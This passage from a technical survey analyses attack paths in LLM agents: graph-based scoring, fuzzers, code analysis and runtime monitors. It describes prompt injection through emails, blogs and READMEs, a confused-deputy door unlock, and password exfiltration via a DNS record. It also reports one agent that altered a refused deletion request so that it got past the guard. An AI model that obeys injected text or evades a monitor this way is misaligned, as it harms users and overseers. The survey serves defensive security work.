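ATAG lists the paths by starting at every rule that depends only on facts and extending each path one step at a time. If a conclusion enables several further steps, ATAG copies the path for each one.

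A step's score is the product of its preconditions' risks and the risk score of the rule it applies. A vulnerability's risk is its success rate from the database, and an earlier conclusion's risk is the one already calculated for it. If several steps lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion takes the highest of their scores. The following example sets each rule's risk score to 1.

Suppose that the three attacks on the trip planner have success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These are invented numbers, since Gandhi and colleagues report no path scores for either application. The risks are then:

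- City agent: 0.6
- Research agent: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- Itinerary agent, and so the whole path: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

If another route to a misleading itinerary scored 0.2, the final risk would be 0.2.

The product equals the probability of the whole attack only if each rate is the chance that a step works after the earlier ones have worked. Separate tests don't measure that, so multiplying their rates assumes the steps succeed independently. Since all three agents use the same model, wording that works on one may well work on the others. If every text that works at the hardest step also worked at the other two, the probability would be 0.4, which is the figure Van hamme and colleagues' formula would give, since it takes the minimum.

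Taking the maximum assumes that extra routes don't improve an attacker's chance of success. A second route usually does improve it, unless the weaker route works only when the stronger one does.

Another missing quantity is the chance that the agent follows a path at all in a given task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) calculates a path's risk by multiplying this chance by the chance of harm once the agent follows the path. For example, a hostile travel blog has no effect on a run in which the research agent never opens it.

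ATAG's scoring can also count the same step several times. In the email case, the leak of mail data depends on wrong sorting and on the leaked system prompt, and both depend on the same malicious fetch. If all six steps had a success rate of 0.5 and each counted once, the risk would be 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. The published rules give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, because they count the injection four times and the fetch twice. Attacks with many shared preconditions therefore look much less likely than they are, and could be given too low a priority.

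ATAG also scores each agent separately, multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of links, which is only a rough measure of impact. In the email responder, the drafting agent sends out the stolen data, but it would rank below the orchestrator because it has three links and the orchestrator has four.

### What the rules leave out

MulVAL's rules describe general methods of attack, so covering a newly discovered flaw requires only a new fact. ATAG's rules name particular attacks, such as malicious link injection, so adding a new attack to the database doesn't change the graph until somebody also writes a rule for it. None of the rules published for the two cases use the facts about tools, so the graph is the same whether or not an agent can delete files.

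The rules can also miss a simpler version of the attack they describe. In the trip planner, the research agent counts as vulnerable only if the attacker first compromises the city agent through the user's request. If the developers sanitise that request, the graph shows no path, even though the research agent could still find a hostile blog through an ordinary search. The email rules have the same gap. They require an injection at the orchestrator, although the attacker's text arrives with the fetched mail. They also require a leaked system prompt before mail data can be stolen, although a lucky attacker could succeed without it and skip the first email.

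Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. Because they wrote the rules for those attacks, this shows that the notation can express them, but it is weak evidence that ATAG would find an unfamiliar path in a third application. Both applications also use the same model and development framework.

A misspelt name in the facts could also hide a real attack path without an error message. The paper's printed facts call one agent both `travelResearch` and `travelRsrch`. Datalog treats these as two different agents, so the printed version wouldn't produce the trip planner's path. This may be only a typo in the paper.

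Language models could write parts of the formal model. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses one to draft MulVAL rules for penetration testing, but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work. *ThreatForest* (2026) generates attack trees from source code and produced structurally valid output for seven cloud systems, though the threats in a valid tree may not be real. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) builds its graph partly from an agent's behavior at runtime, which should leave fewer facts missing, but it still checks the paths against predefined rules.

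### Loops

A small graph can contain many paths. Ten successive steps with two alternatives each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and adding a loop makes the number infinite because a path can go around the loop any number of times.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts AI systems by how freely the model controls the workflow. A designer can list every path through a fixed sequence of calls, or through a workflow that branches but never returns to an earlier point. An agent that decides for itself whether to call another tool or revise its plan creates a loop in the workflow, and NVIDIA considers it generally intractable to list all the possible paths in advance. The office assistant has five kinds of action, so there are 5¹⁰ (almost 9.8 million) possible sequences of ten actions, and a run can be longer than that.

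The office rules also contain a loop, since a hostile context can write a hostile note and the note can make a later context hostile. The eight paths in the hand-made list pass through memory at most once, and each additional pass allowed would add four more paths. ATAG's published search doesn't check whether it has already visited a conclusion, so it would never finish on this graph. Neither of ATAG's two test cases contains a loop.

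One solution is to set a bound, such as a maximum path length. The search then always finishes, but it misses any attack that exceeds the bound. If the bound allows only one pass through memory, for example, the search would miss an attack in which an attacker plants half of an instruction in one session and the rest in another.

The other solution is to merge paths that leave the attacker in the same position. MulVAL's engine does this by deriving each conclusion only once, so with the office rules it stops after three conclusions, despite the loop. The resulting graph shows whether the document can leak and which controls would prevent it. However, it doesn't show how many paths there are, and it no longer distinguishes a note planted yesterday from one planted a month ago.

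NVIDIA recommends controls that don't need a list of attack paths. Once untrusted data enters a run, the software marks the run as tainted and blocks sensitive tools or asks for approval again. In an agent with loops, untrusted text can reach any later step, so the mark soon covers everything the agent does and the user may face many approval requests.

### A larger test with bounded search

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines bounding and merging in a tool called KnotScryer. The tool examines skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when needed. In one demonstration, an agent has one skill for reading mail and another for sending it. A phishing email asks for the company's audit information and names the sending skill. When the user asks the agent only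 to check the mail and handle what's needed, the agent sends the attacker contract amounts from another message.

KnotScryer connects two skills only if their data types match, the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input, and the skills' files contain evidence for the connection. It then searches for paths that carry private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation. The search limits path length and the number of results per policy. It merges search states that share an origin and a status under the policy, but keeps different origins separate because they may need different fixes.

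It found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that the ClawHub marketplace had labelled clean. Each chain was then tested in three agent frameworks with three models, and counted as exploited if at least one of two attempts worked. The average success rate was 79.2%.

The individual results show that an attack success rate measured in one agent framework can be very misleading when applied to another. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 51.1% in OpenClaw and 96.9% in OpenCode. Applying a correction for each framework wouldn't solve this, because the order reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 92.3% in OpenClaw and 68.0% in OpenCode. ATAG's database records rates by attack, technique and model version, but not by framework. Many of its records also come from tests of models outside any agent.

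KnotScryer's high success rate doesn't show how many dangerous chains it missed. The researchers also applied a cruder method, which matches risk labels, to 1,062 popular skills and got 829,462 possible combinations. They tested a random sample of 500 with the model GLM-5.1, and between 1.6% and 40.8% worked, depending on the framework. Even the lowest rate would imply about 13,000 working combinations, whereas KnotScryer reported 13 chains for the same skills. Many of those combinations may exploit the same few weaknesses, and the sample gives only a rough estimate. Still, the gap suggests that a strict search can produce a short, reliable list but miss most of the working paths.

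## Finding attack paths in code and confirming them in a running agent

Someone has to write the facts and rules that ATAG combines, but if an agent's source code is available, software can derive many of the connections from it. The software usually does this by taint analysis, which marks data that an attacker may control and follows it through the program. Copies of the data and anything computed from it are also marked, until a check makes the data safe. If marked data gets from its entry point (the source) to a critical operation (the sink), the software reports a suspected attack path.

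In the web shop, the visitor's search text is the source and the database query is the sink. Taint analysis would report a path if the server pasted the text into the query, but not if it used a parameterised query.

### The link that runs through the model

Agents have a link between source and sink that ordinary taint analysis can't follow. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model can choose among three search tools. The model answers a user's message with the name of a tool and the text to search for. The agent's code looks up that name in its list and starts that tool. One of the tools can run part of the search text as program code, so a user who gets the model to pick it can run code on the server. The developers have since fixed this flaw.

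The code that starts the dangerous tool doesn't name it, because the model supplies the name in its reply while the agent is running. An analysis that works backward from the critical operation therefore stops at the tool's search function, because it finds nothing that calls it. If the analysis assumed that the model may choose any tool at any time, it would report many paths that no message can trigger. The model may also reword what it reads, so the text that reaches a tool may not be a copy of anything the user typed.

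One remedy is to start the trace at the model's output. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports suspected paths across 75 open-source projects. The projects' developers have confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

Liu and colleagues instead let the running agent supply the missing link. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs and watches for failures. It starts from a hand-made list of critical operations and traces the calls leading to each one as far back as the code shows them. The function names along this chain usually describe what the tool is for, so a language model can write a request that should make the agent choose that tool. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions run, and scores the result:

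score = α × (match in meaning) + β × (distance to the operation)^(−k) − penalty

The match in meaning is a score from 0 to 10 for how closely the functions that ran resemble those on the chain. The distance term grows as the run gets closer to the critical operation. It is zero if the analysis can't connect the run to the operation, which leaves only the match in meaning to guide the search. The penalty rises each time AgentFuzz reuses a request, so it doesn't keep trying variations of the same one. AgentFuzz then modifies the most promising request and tries again until it triggers the operation or runs out of time.

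The researchers tested 20 agents that offer web services and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. They confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 received identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. In these tests, the attacker could type requests to the agent. An outsider could exploit a similar flaw in the office assistant only if an email or web page led the model to make the same tool call.

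### How AgentLens builds and searches its graph

AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single message can trigger. Lv and colleagues designed AgentLens to find flaws that combine several weaknesses over a longer task. AgentLens first parses the agent's code and configuration into a graph whose nodes are functions, tools, memory modules and connections to the model. An edge joins two nodes if one calls the other, passes it data or controls whether it runs.

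AgentLens then attaches suspected weaknesses to the nodes. To find them, it searches public vulnerability databases for reports about similar components and uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan the source code with ten sets of checks modelled on OWASP's list of risks for agents. For instance, the coding assistant Aider has a mode in which one model plans changes and another edits the files. The function that hands over the plan switches off a check on the plan's contents, so AgentLens marks that function as weak. AgentLens also records safeguards, such as input checks, permission rules and approval requests, at the nodes they protect.

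The path search runs depth-first from every entry point, following each branch to its end before trying the next. Every route that reaches a critical operation is a candidate path. Many candidates overlap because agents repeat their reasoning and tool calls. AgentLens drops paths that lie entirely inside other paths, groups the rest by entry point, critical operation and weaknesses, and keeps one path from each group. This leaves fewer paths to test, but two paths in the same group may pass different safeguards, so a discarded path could work even if the retained one fails.

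AgentLens ranks the retained paths with this formula:

priority = 0.7 × (severity ÷ highest severity) − 0.3 × (length ÷ greatest length)

A path's severity is the sum of its weaknesses' scores, and its length reflects how many components it passes through. The highest severity and greatest length are taken from the retained paths. Lv and colleagues subtract length because a longer path requires the attacker to meet more conditions.

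The formula can still favour the harder of two paths. In the office assistant, suppose that each exploitable boundary is a weakness with a score of 1 and that length is the number of crossings. The direct mail path (B2, B4, B8) has two weaknesses and three crossings. The mail path through memory (B2, B5, B6, B4, B8) has four weaknesses and five crossings. If these are the only two paths, the priorities are:

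- Direct: 0.7 × 2/4 − 0.3 × 3/5 = 0.17
- Through memory: 0.7 × 4/4 − 0.3 × 5/5 = 0.40

The memory path ranks higher even though it requires every step of the direct path plus two more. Adding up severities raises a path's score with each weakness, even though an attacker has to exploit all of them. Multiplying success rates, as ATAG does, would rank the direct path first. The choice of weights didn't affect the published results, because Lv and colleagues tested every retained path.

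To validate a path, a language model writes a test input suited to the path's weaknesses and safeguards. It then writes a scenario of up to five turns that leads the agent through a plausible task to the critical operation. Several turns are necessary because some operations become available only after earlier work, such as creating the file that a later step runs. The researchers decided in advance what would count as a violation for each type of vulnerability, and security experts reviewed the findings.

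In one of these tests, AgentLens connected two weaknesses in Aider. One function picks a web address out of a message and asks the user to confirm the download, and another fetches the address. Neither checks where the address leads. The test project's README presented an internal address of the cloud server as a source of documentation, and over four turns the scenario led Aider to request it. In this kind of attack, called server-side request forgery, the attacker gets a program to contact an address that the attacker may be unable to reach directly. The confirmation didn't prevent the attack because it established only that the user wanted a download.

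However, the user in the test scenario asked Aider to fetch the address. The test therefore shows that Aider does not check destinations, but it is weaker evidence that someone who controls only the README could cause the request. Lv and colleagues include direct interactions with the agent in their attacker model, and for at least two of the 12 flaws they have published, the harmful input is the user's own request or file path. An analyst concerned about outsiders would have to retest those attack paths with an ordinary user.

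### What AgentLens found

Lv and colleagues tested five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Lines of code | Nodes with suspected weaknesses | Retained paths | Validated vulnerabilities | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
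| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 | 200 |

The number of suspected weaknesses poorly predicted the number of vulnerabilities. Goose had almost ten times as many weak nodes as Roo-Code, but only two more validated vulnerabilities. Lv and colleagues explain that most of Goose's nodes are marked as weak because its tools widely accept outside parameters without enough checking. Many of those nodes apparently lie on the same few routes or on no route to a critical operation.

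Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers. Six of these are classed as code injection and two as path traversal, which means reading or changing files outside the permitted folder. The classes are somewhat arbitrary. A hostile coding standard made both Aider and MetaGPT write unsafe database queries, but the catalogue lists one flaw as SQL injection and the other as code injection.

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents have, so Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw that they could reproduce. It found 15 and reported no false ones. These flaws may have been in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AgentLens. The researchers checked this by running the model alone three times, and it found zero, two and two of the flaws. Most of the result seems to come from the method rather than from what the model had memorized.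 However, the 20 flaws were a selection with clear and serious consequences.

The number of validated vulnerabilities also depends partly on chance. When the researchers generated tests for Aider five times from the same graph, four runs validated seven vulnerabilities and one validated eight. A different model, GLM-5.2, also found seven.

### Comparing three tools on the same agents

Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on Aider and on Langflow, a low-code builder for AI applications. Agent Audit examines an agent's code and configuration without running it. On Langflow, AgentLens found 11 validated vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, Agent Audit found three and AgentFuzz found none.

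Suspected attack paths in code do not always lead to working attacks. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 call chains leading to 44 critical operations. The researchers removed chains that lay outside Aider's normal work, such as maintenance scripts, and chains with no meaningful entry point. AgentFuzz then produced 30 test messages from the remaining chains, and none reached its target. Agent Audit had a different problem. On Langflow, for example, it reported dummy passwords in test files as exposed credentials, although they did no harm when the agent ran.

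The comparison probably favors AgentLens, because its own developers ran it. They say they followed AgentFuzz's evaluation procedure, but AgentFuzz's developers might have adapted their tool better to Aider. AgentFuzz looks only for taint-style flaws that one message can trigger, and its developers tested it on web services, whereas Aider runs in a terminal. The claim that AgentLens detects 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities is based on Langflow alone (11 ÷ 3). Still, all 30 messages failed, which supports using several turns to test agents whose work builds up over a conversation.

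### Why a list of critical operations isn't enough

Taint analysis requires a specification of which operations are critical, and AgentFuzz uses a fixed list of functions, such as those that can run code or query a database. Such a list can leave out entire kinds of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent use excessive resources, and which found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. An ordinary operation can cause this harm if the agent repeats it often enough, so a list of dangerous functions might not include it. The list could also omit the office assistant's mail connector, because the code for sending mail may look like any other request to a server.

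A list also can't distinguish safe uses of an operation from dangerous ones. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that all run a system command. The first takes the command directly from the agent's input. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the input has no effect. The third checks the input against a set of permitted commands. A search for the operation alone would report all three.

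Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, still starts from a list of operations but builds a small graph around each one. It traces backward to check whether outside input may influence the operation, then records any trust boundary on the way, any visible safeguard, and the type of effect. These entries are evidence for a reviewer, not proof that a safeguard works or that an attacker can reach the operation.

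Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 agent projects. The run took 51 minutes and identified 23,866 operations to consider. It found a possible influence from outside input for 41% of them and a possible safeguard for 13%. The share with a possible influence ranged from 84% for writing files to 2% for controlling a browser, and was 11% for calls to external tools. The low figures may partly reflect connections that the code doesn't show, such as the model's choice of tool. AgentSecGraph recorded a trust boundary for exactly the operations where it found a possible influence, so the study doesn't separately measure how well it detects boundaries.

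Cui tested how much context the graphs preserve by comparing them with two simpler versions on nine cases. The full graphs kept 91.1% of the relevant information, compared with 40.0% for a graph without sources and safeguards and 20.0% for the operation alone. The full graphs also showed all five known safeguards, while the simpler versions showed none because they have no place to record them. The test did not measure whether the graphs help reviewers find more vulnerabilities, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

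### From suspected to validated paths

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 projects. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use. An agent running a command or writing a file during a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the test has found an attack.

| Search | What it suspected | What testing confirmed |
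|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz on Aider | 171 call chains | No critical operation reached with 30 messages |
| AgentLens on five agents | 70 paths | 44 vulnerabilities |
| AgentSecGraph on 67 projects | 23,866 operations | One vulnerability among 22 reproduced behaviours |

The rows count different things, so their ratios don't show which tool is best. AgentLens tested every path it kept, but only after discarding many candidates. Cui tested very few of the 23,866 operations and didn't choose them at random, so the result can't show how common vulnerabilities are among the rest.

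An analyst should record which suspected paths nobody has tested, which ones a test failed to trigger, and which ones a named control blocks. If a test triggers a path, the record should state what harm resulted and who supplied each input. For the office assistant, the test email proposed for B2 could confirm only the direct path from mail to mail. The other seven paths would still be supported only by reasoning about the design.

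### Following calls while the agent runs

Software can also trace a path as the agent takes it and block the last step. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, which builds a graph during each request. The graph begins with the user, the agent and an arrow between them. Each tool call adds a node, and the tool's result adds an arrow back to the agent. Messages between agents and text from searchable databases also add arrows. Before a tool call goes ahead, SEAGENT compares the graph with a set of forbidden patterns.

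In one example, a user installs a search agent from an unverified source. Hidden instructions in the agent tell it to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it uses the smart-lock agent as a confused deputy. The attack path runs from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAGENT blocks the call because it forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many steps lie between them.

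The patterns rely on labels that people assign, with help from a language model, before the agent runs. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trusted or private. SEAGENT checks only whether information from one place could have influenced an action in another, not whether a text contains an attack.

No attack succeeded against SEAGENT on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAGENT raised none in tasks with one or two tools, but wrongly blocked two tasks (5.13%) among those with three or more. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but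 anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so this would remove the alarm by ignoring a real entry point for attacks.

The office assistant would probably have this problem all the time. One of SEAGENT's patterns forbids moderately or highly sensitive actions after the agent has read unchecked outside text. If the company labeled outgoing mail as moderately or highly sensitive, the assistant couldn't do its normal job of reading a supplier's quote and then mailing a summary to the purchasing team. SEAGENT can ask the user instead of blocking the call, but then protection depends on the user noticing attacks. The low false-alarm rate on API-Bank is only weak evidence that SEAGENT would raise few false alarms in this kind of work.

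SEAGENT clears the graph and the agent's context after each request, so that an old web search doesn't make every later action suspicious. A separate model selects the earlier requests and tool results that the new request needs, and SEAGENT restores the arrows showing where they came from. If the model selected text from a hostile email sent on Monday, that text would still count as outside text on Friday. In tests with this memory on, SEAGENT got 68.29% of tool calls right on average, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83.

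SEAGENT assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy, and its labels don't change while the agent runs. If a tool does something its label doesn't cover, the graph won't show it. Ji and colleagues describe examples of attacks between agents, such as the smart lock, but report no large-scale test.

### Following the data itself

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the text an agent sends out with the text it has read. It works at the harness and stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments from files, web pages and tool results, together with their sources. When a tool call would carry data across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for matching fragments in the parts of the call that leave the system.

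It also checks who authorised the call. The company can permit a tool in advance, or the harness can report that a user has approved a particular call. By default, a user's approval covers only that call's exact arguments, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. A statement in a document that the user has approved all refunds doesn't count as an approval, even if the model treats it as true.

The two checks matter together when a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, a public entry that helps computers find a website. The value is actually a password, which the attacker can then read in the record. The agent may be allowed to read the file and update the record, so the problem can be detected only by checking where the value came from. Zhang and colleagues tested a harmless version of this attack without AGATE. They explain how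 AGATE's data check would apply, but they didn't measure whether it would block the attack.

The evidence on blocking is limited. AGATE could only record tool calls on OpenCode, but it could block them on DeepSeek Harness. In 12 business scenarios, agents made the type of call the attacker wanted in all 12 on OpenCode and in two on DeepSeek Harness. The platforms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message. In the other case, AGATE refused the agent's request to permanently delete a mailbox, but the agent changed the parameters and the new request reached the simulated deletion tool.

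AGATE also interrupted harmless work, refusing at least one action in six of 11 ordinary file tasks. Of the eight refusals, five occurred because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read, and two because file names happened to match. The evaluation didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

An incident investigator can rebuild the graph of what the agent did from AGATE's records. The rebuilt graph matched the one recorded live in all 63 scenarios on both platforms. The match shows that the stored records are consistent, but events that AGATE never observed would be missing from both graphs. AGATE captured 334 of the 376 steps the researchers expected on DeepSeek Harness (89%) and 328 of 376 on OpenCode (87%). In an earlier test on OpenClaw, a tool caused an effect about 25 seconds after it had finished, and the records contained no event for that effect. AGATE can also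 miss what happens inside programs that a tool starts or on remote servers.

In the office, AGATE could allow a reworded summary of a supplier's quote that SEAGENT would block. AGATE might refuse a summary that copied a line from the quote, depending on which recipients the company had declared trustworthy. If a hostile email told the assistant to translate the confidential price list before sending it out, the fragments might no longer match, and AGATE could let the assistant send the list.

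## Measuring a reduction in exploitable boundaries

A company that finds attack paths in its assistant will probably change the design and then want to know how much the change achieved. It can count the exploitable boundaries before and after the change to find out.

### The before-and-after count

The analyst works in four steps:

1. Fix the list of boundaries, the attacker model and the evidence required for a verdict.
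2. Judge every boundary of the old version by the three questions about influence, authority and controls.
3. Judge the new version in the same way, adding any boundary that the redesign creates.
4. Calculate the reduction:

reduction = 1 − (exploitable boundaries after ÷ exploitable boundaries before)

The list of boundaries has to stay the same for both versions, because an analyst who splits mail into body and attachments in only one of them changes the count without changing the software. The attacker has to stay the same too, since a redesign looks better if the analyst assumes a weaker attacker in the second analysis without saying so.

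Both versions must also be judged by the same standard of evidence, which is easier to get wrong. The analyst inferred the verdicts on the original office assistant from its design. Suppose the analyst then sends 20 hostile emails to the new version, none of them works, and the analyst records B2 as "not exploitable". The count of exploitable boundaries falls by one, although the company has put no control on incoming mail. For a fair comparison, the analyst would have to send the same emails to the old version or judge both versions by their design.

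New boundaries matter because a redesign can move a problem instead of removing it. If the company replaced the assistant's memory with a notes service run by another firm, B5 and B6 would disappear, but text would cross to and from that firm's server. The reduction is negative if a redesign opens more exploitable boundaries than it closes.

Redesign X of the office assistant makes two changes. The harness still opens the web pages the model requests, but displays them to the employee in a separate window instead of adding their text to the context. The assistant also no longer keeps notes between sessions.

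| Boundary | Original | Redesign X | Reason for the verdict on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: user requests | Not exploitable | Not exploitable | Outsiders still can't log in |
| B2: incoming mail | Exploitable | Exploitable | There is still no control |
| B3: web pages into context | Exploitable | Closed | Page text no longer reaches the model |
| B4: internal documents | Not exploitable | Not exploitable | Outsiders still can't write documents |
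| B5: writing memory | Exploitable | Closed | There is no memory |
| B6: reading memory | Exploitable | Closed | There is no memory |
| B7: web requests | Exploitable | Exploitable | The model still writes the addresses |
| B8: outgoing mail | Exploitable | Exploitable | There is still no control |
| New: web pages into the window | Did not exist | Not exploitable | The window has no access to mail or documents and passes nothing to the model |

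The number of exploitable boundaries falls from six to three, a reduction of 50%. Because the initial count is only six, a single changed verdict moves the result by almost 17 percentage points, so the analyst should publish both counts along with the percentage. X also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer compare a supplier's quote with prices on the web and the employee has to read the pages instead.

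### From boundaries to the chance of theft

X also cuts the number of paths for stealing a document from eight to two, a 75% reduction. Both remaining paths begin with a hostile email and continue through the document search. The document then leaves in either a web request or an email.

To estimate the reduction in the chance of a theft, which neither percentage measures, the analyst needs a probability for each step. In this example, which uses invented values, each entry (mail or web page) makes the model follow the attacker's instructions with probability 0.3, and each exit (web request or mail) lets the document out with probability 0.9. The two entries and two exits succeed or fail independently, the assistant can always read the document, and the attacker tries every route. The calculation leaves out the paths through memory.

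The theft succeeds if at least one entry and at least one exit work. The chance that at least one of several things works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

- Original: (1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.51 × 0.99 ≈ 0.505
- Redesign X: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297

Removing one of the two entries reduces the chance of theft by about 41%, but the remaining entry still leads to two good exits.

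X's two paths are not independent, because both begin with the same email and both fail if the model ignores it. Each path works with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and treating them as independent would give a probability of 1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.467 that at least one works, which is too high. An analyst who compared 0.467 with the correct 0.505 for the original would wrongly conclude that X does almost nothing.

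Independence between the entries is also doubtful, since the same model reads the mail and the web pages. Suppose that an instruction that works in either place always works in the other. The second entry then adds no risk, so the original assistant's chance of theft is also 0.297 and closing B3 does not reduce it. The real reduction from closing B3 is probably between 0% and 41%. Removing memory should reduce the chance of theft further, because the attacker can no longer wait for a later session.

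### Earlier measures of attack surface

The attack surface of a system is, roughly, everything an attacker could use to get in or do damage. Michael Howard, who also helped to match STRIDE's threats to diagram elements, proposed the relative attack surface quotient at Microsoft in 2003 to compare versions of Windows. He listed kinds of features that attackers had often exploited, such as open network sockets, services running with high privileges and weak file permissions. Each kind has a weight, and the quotient adds up the weighted counts:

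quotient = Σ (weight of a kind of feature × number of such features)

The quotient is relative because it is meaningful only for comparing systems with the same list of features and the same weights. It also counts a feature whether or not anyone can exploit it. For the office assistant, it would give some weight to B1 and B4, which the exploitability test leaves out.

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing made the idea more systematic in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They consider three kinds of resources an attacker can use: the program's methods (pieces of code that take input or give output), its communication channels and its stored data. For each resource, they divide the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort needed to reach it. An attacker could do a lot of damage with a method that runs with an administrator's rights, and would need a lot of effort to reach one that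 only an administrator can call. They then add up the ratios for each kind of resource, which gives three numbers.

This ratio distinguishes cases that a yes-or-no verdict would group together. Anyone with an employee's address can use B2, while influencing a web page that the assistant will open may take more work. But the ratio depends on the numbers someone assigns to privileges and access rights. There are also three scores instead of one, so a redesign can improve the score for methods while worsening the score for data, and the reader has to decide whether it helped overall. Manadhata and Wing don't claim that a smaller attack surface means fewer flaws in the code.

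k-zero-day safety, which Lingyu Wang, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues introduced in 2010, measures networks by how much an attacker would have to discover. A zero-day flaw is one that the defenders don't know about. The number k is the smallest number of different zero-day flaws that an attacker needs in order to reach a given asset, so a larger k is better. The same flaw on ten machines counts once, because an attacker who has found it can use it on all of them. MulVAL's test with hypothetical flaws asks a related question. If the policy survives every single added flaw but fails for some pair, k is two.

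For the office assistant, k is zero. The attacker needs no undiscovered flaw, because models are already known to sometimes follow instructions in emails. Under redesign X, k is still zero. It would rise to one if the company allowed only listed recipients at B8 and only listed websites at B7, and the attacker controlled none of them, because the attacker would then need an undiscovered flaw in at least one of the two controls. By this measure, X's 50% reduction brings no improvement, while the two lists do. However, k alone is too strict a measure, because it ignores how often a known weakness works.

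Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun propose several measures that an analyst can compute from records of an agent's runs, including the unsafe action rate, the time needed to contain an attack, and the privilege escalation distance. Judging by its name, the last probably counts the steps between the attacker's foothold and a privileged effect. If each crossing is a step, the shortest theft of a document takes three (B2, B4, B8), both in the original and under X. A distance of this kind changes only if a redesign blocks the shortest routes, and it counts a step that nearly always works the same as one that nearly always fails.

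### Counting the tools an agent can see

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) count tools instead of boundaries. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, they argue that every tool the model can see is a form of temporary authority. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need a tool for sending one, and if the model can see that tool, security depends on the model refusing to misuse it.

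They give each tool a risk level. Tools that only read or search are low risk, tools that make reversible changes are medium, and tools whose effects are irreversible, visible outside or move money are high. A medium-risk or high-risk tool also has a set of authorisation conditions, such as a confirmed recipient. If V is the set of visible tools and s the set of facts established so far, the three measures are:

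- Attack surface: AS(V) = the number of tools in V with medium or high risk
- Unauthorised exposure: UE(V) = the number of those tools whose authorisation conditions are not all in s
- Weighted attack surface: WAS(V) = the sum of the risk weights of all tools in V, with 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise an email. If sending mail is its only risky tool and nobody has confirmed a recipient, AS is 1, UE is 1 and WAS is 4. If the harness hides the tool until the employee confirms a recipient, all three fall to zero. The attacker could still get a document out through B7, though, because opening a web page looks like reading. The browser should arguably be labelled high risk under the outside visibility criterion, since the website's owner sees the address. With that label, the assistant starts at AS 2 and WAS 8, and hiding the mail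 tool only halves both.

The tools therefore need to be labelled carefully. Two annotators labelled those in the benchmark and used the higher level when they disagreed. The weight of 4 has a weaker justification. Iyer and Suresh Babu describe it as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do that. They argue that the exact value hardly matters when their method chooses between sequences of tools, because a second, adjustable setting multiplies it. The weighted attack surface has no such setting, so the weight affects the measured reduction. For example, if a redesign hides one high-risk tool and leaves four medium-risk ones visible, the measure falls by 50% with a weight of 4 and by 43% with a weight of 3.

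Risk-Aware Causal Gating shows an agent a risky tool only if the tool lies on a shortest suitable path to the user's goal and its authorisation conditions are met. On the paper's own benchmark, the method eliminated both unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and the high-risk calls that injected text tried to cause, while agents still completed tasks that required authorisation. Runs with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The elimination of unauthorised exposure nearly follows from the design, because the gate hides exactly the tools that this metric counts, so the blocked calls and completed tasks are better evidence. The defence collapsed when injected text could forge an authorisation.

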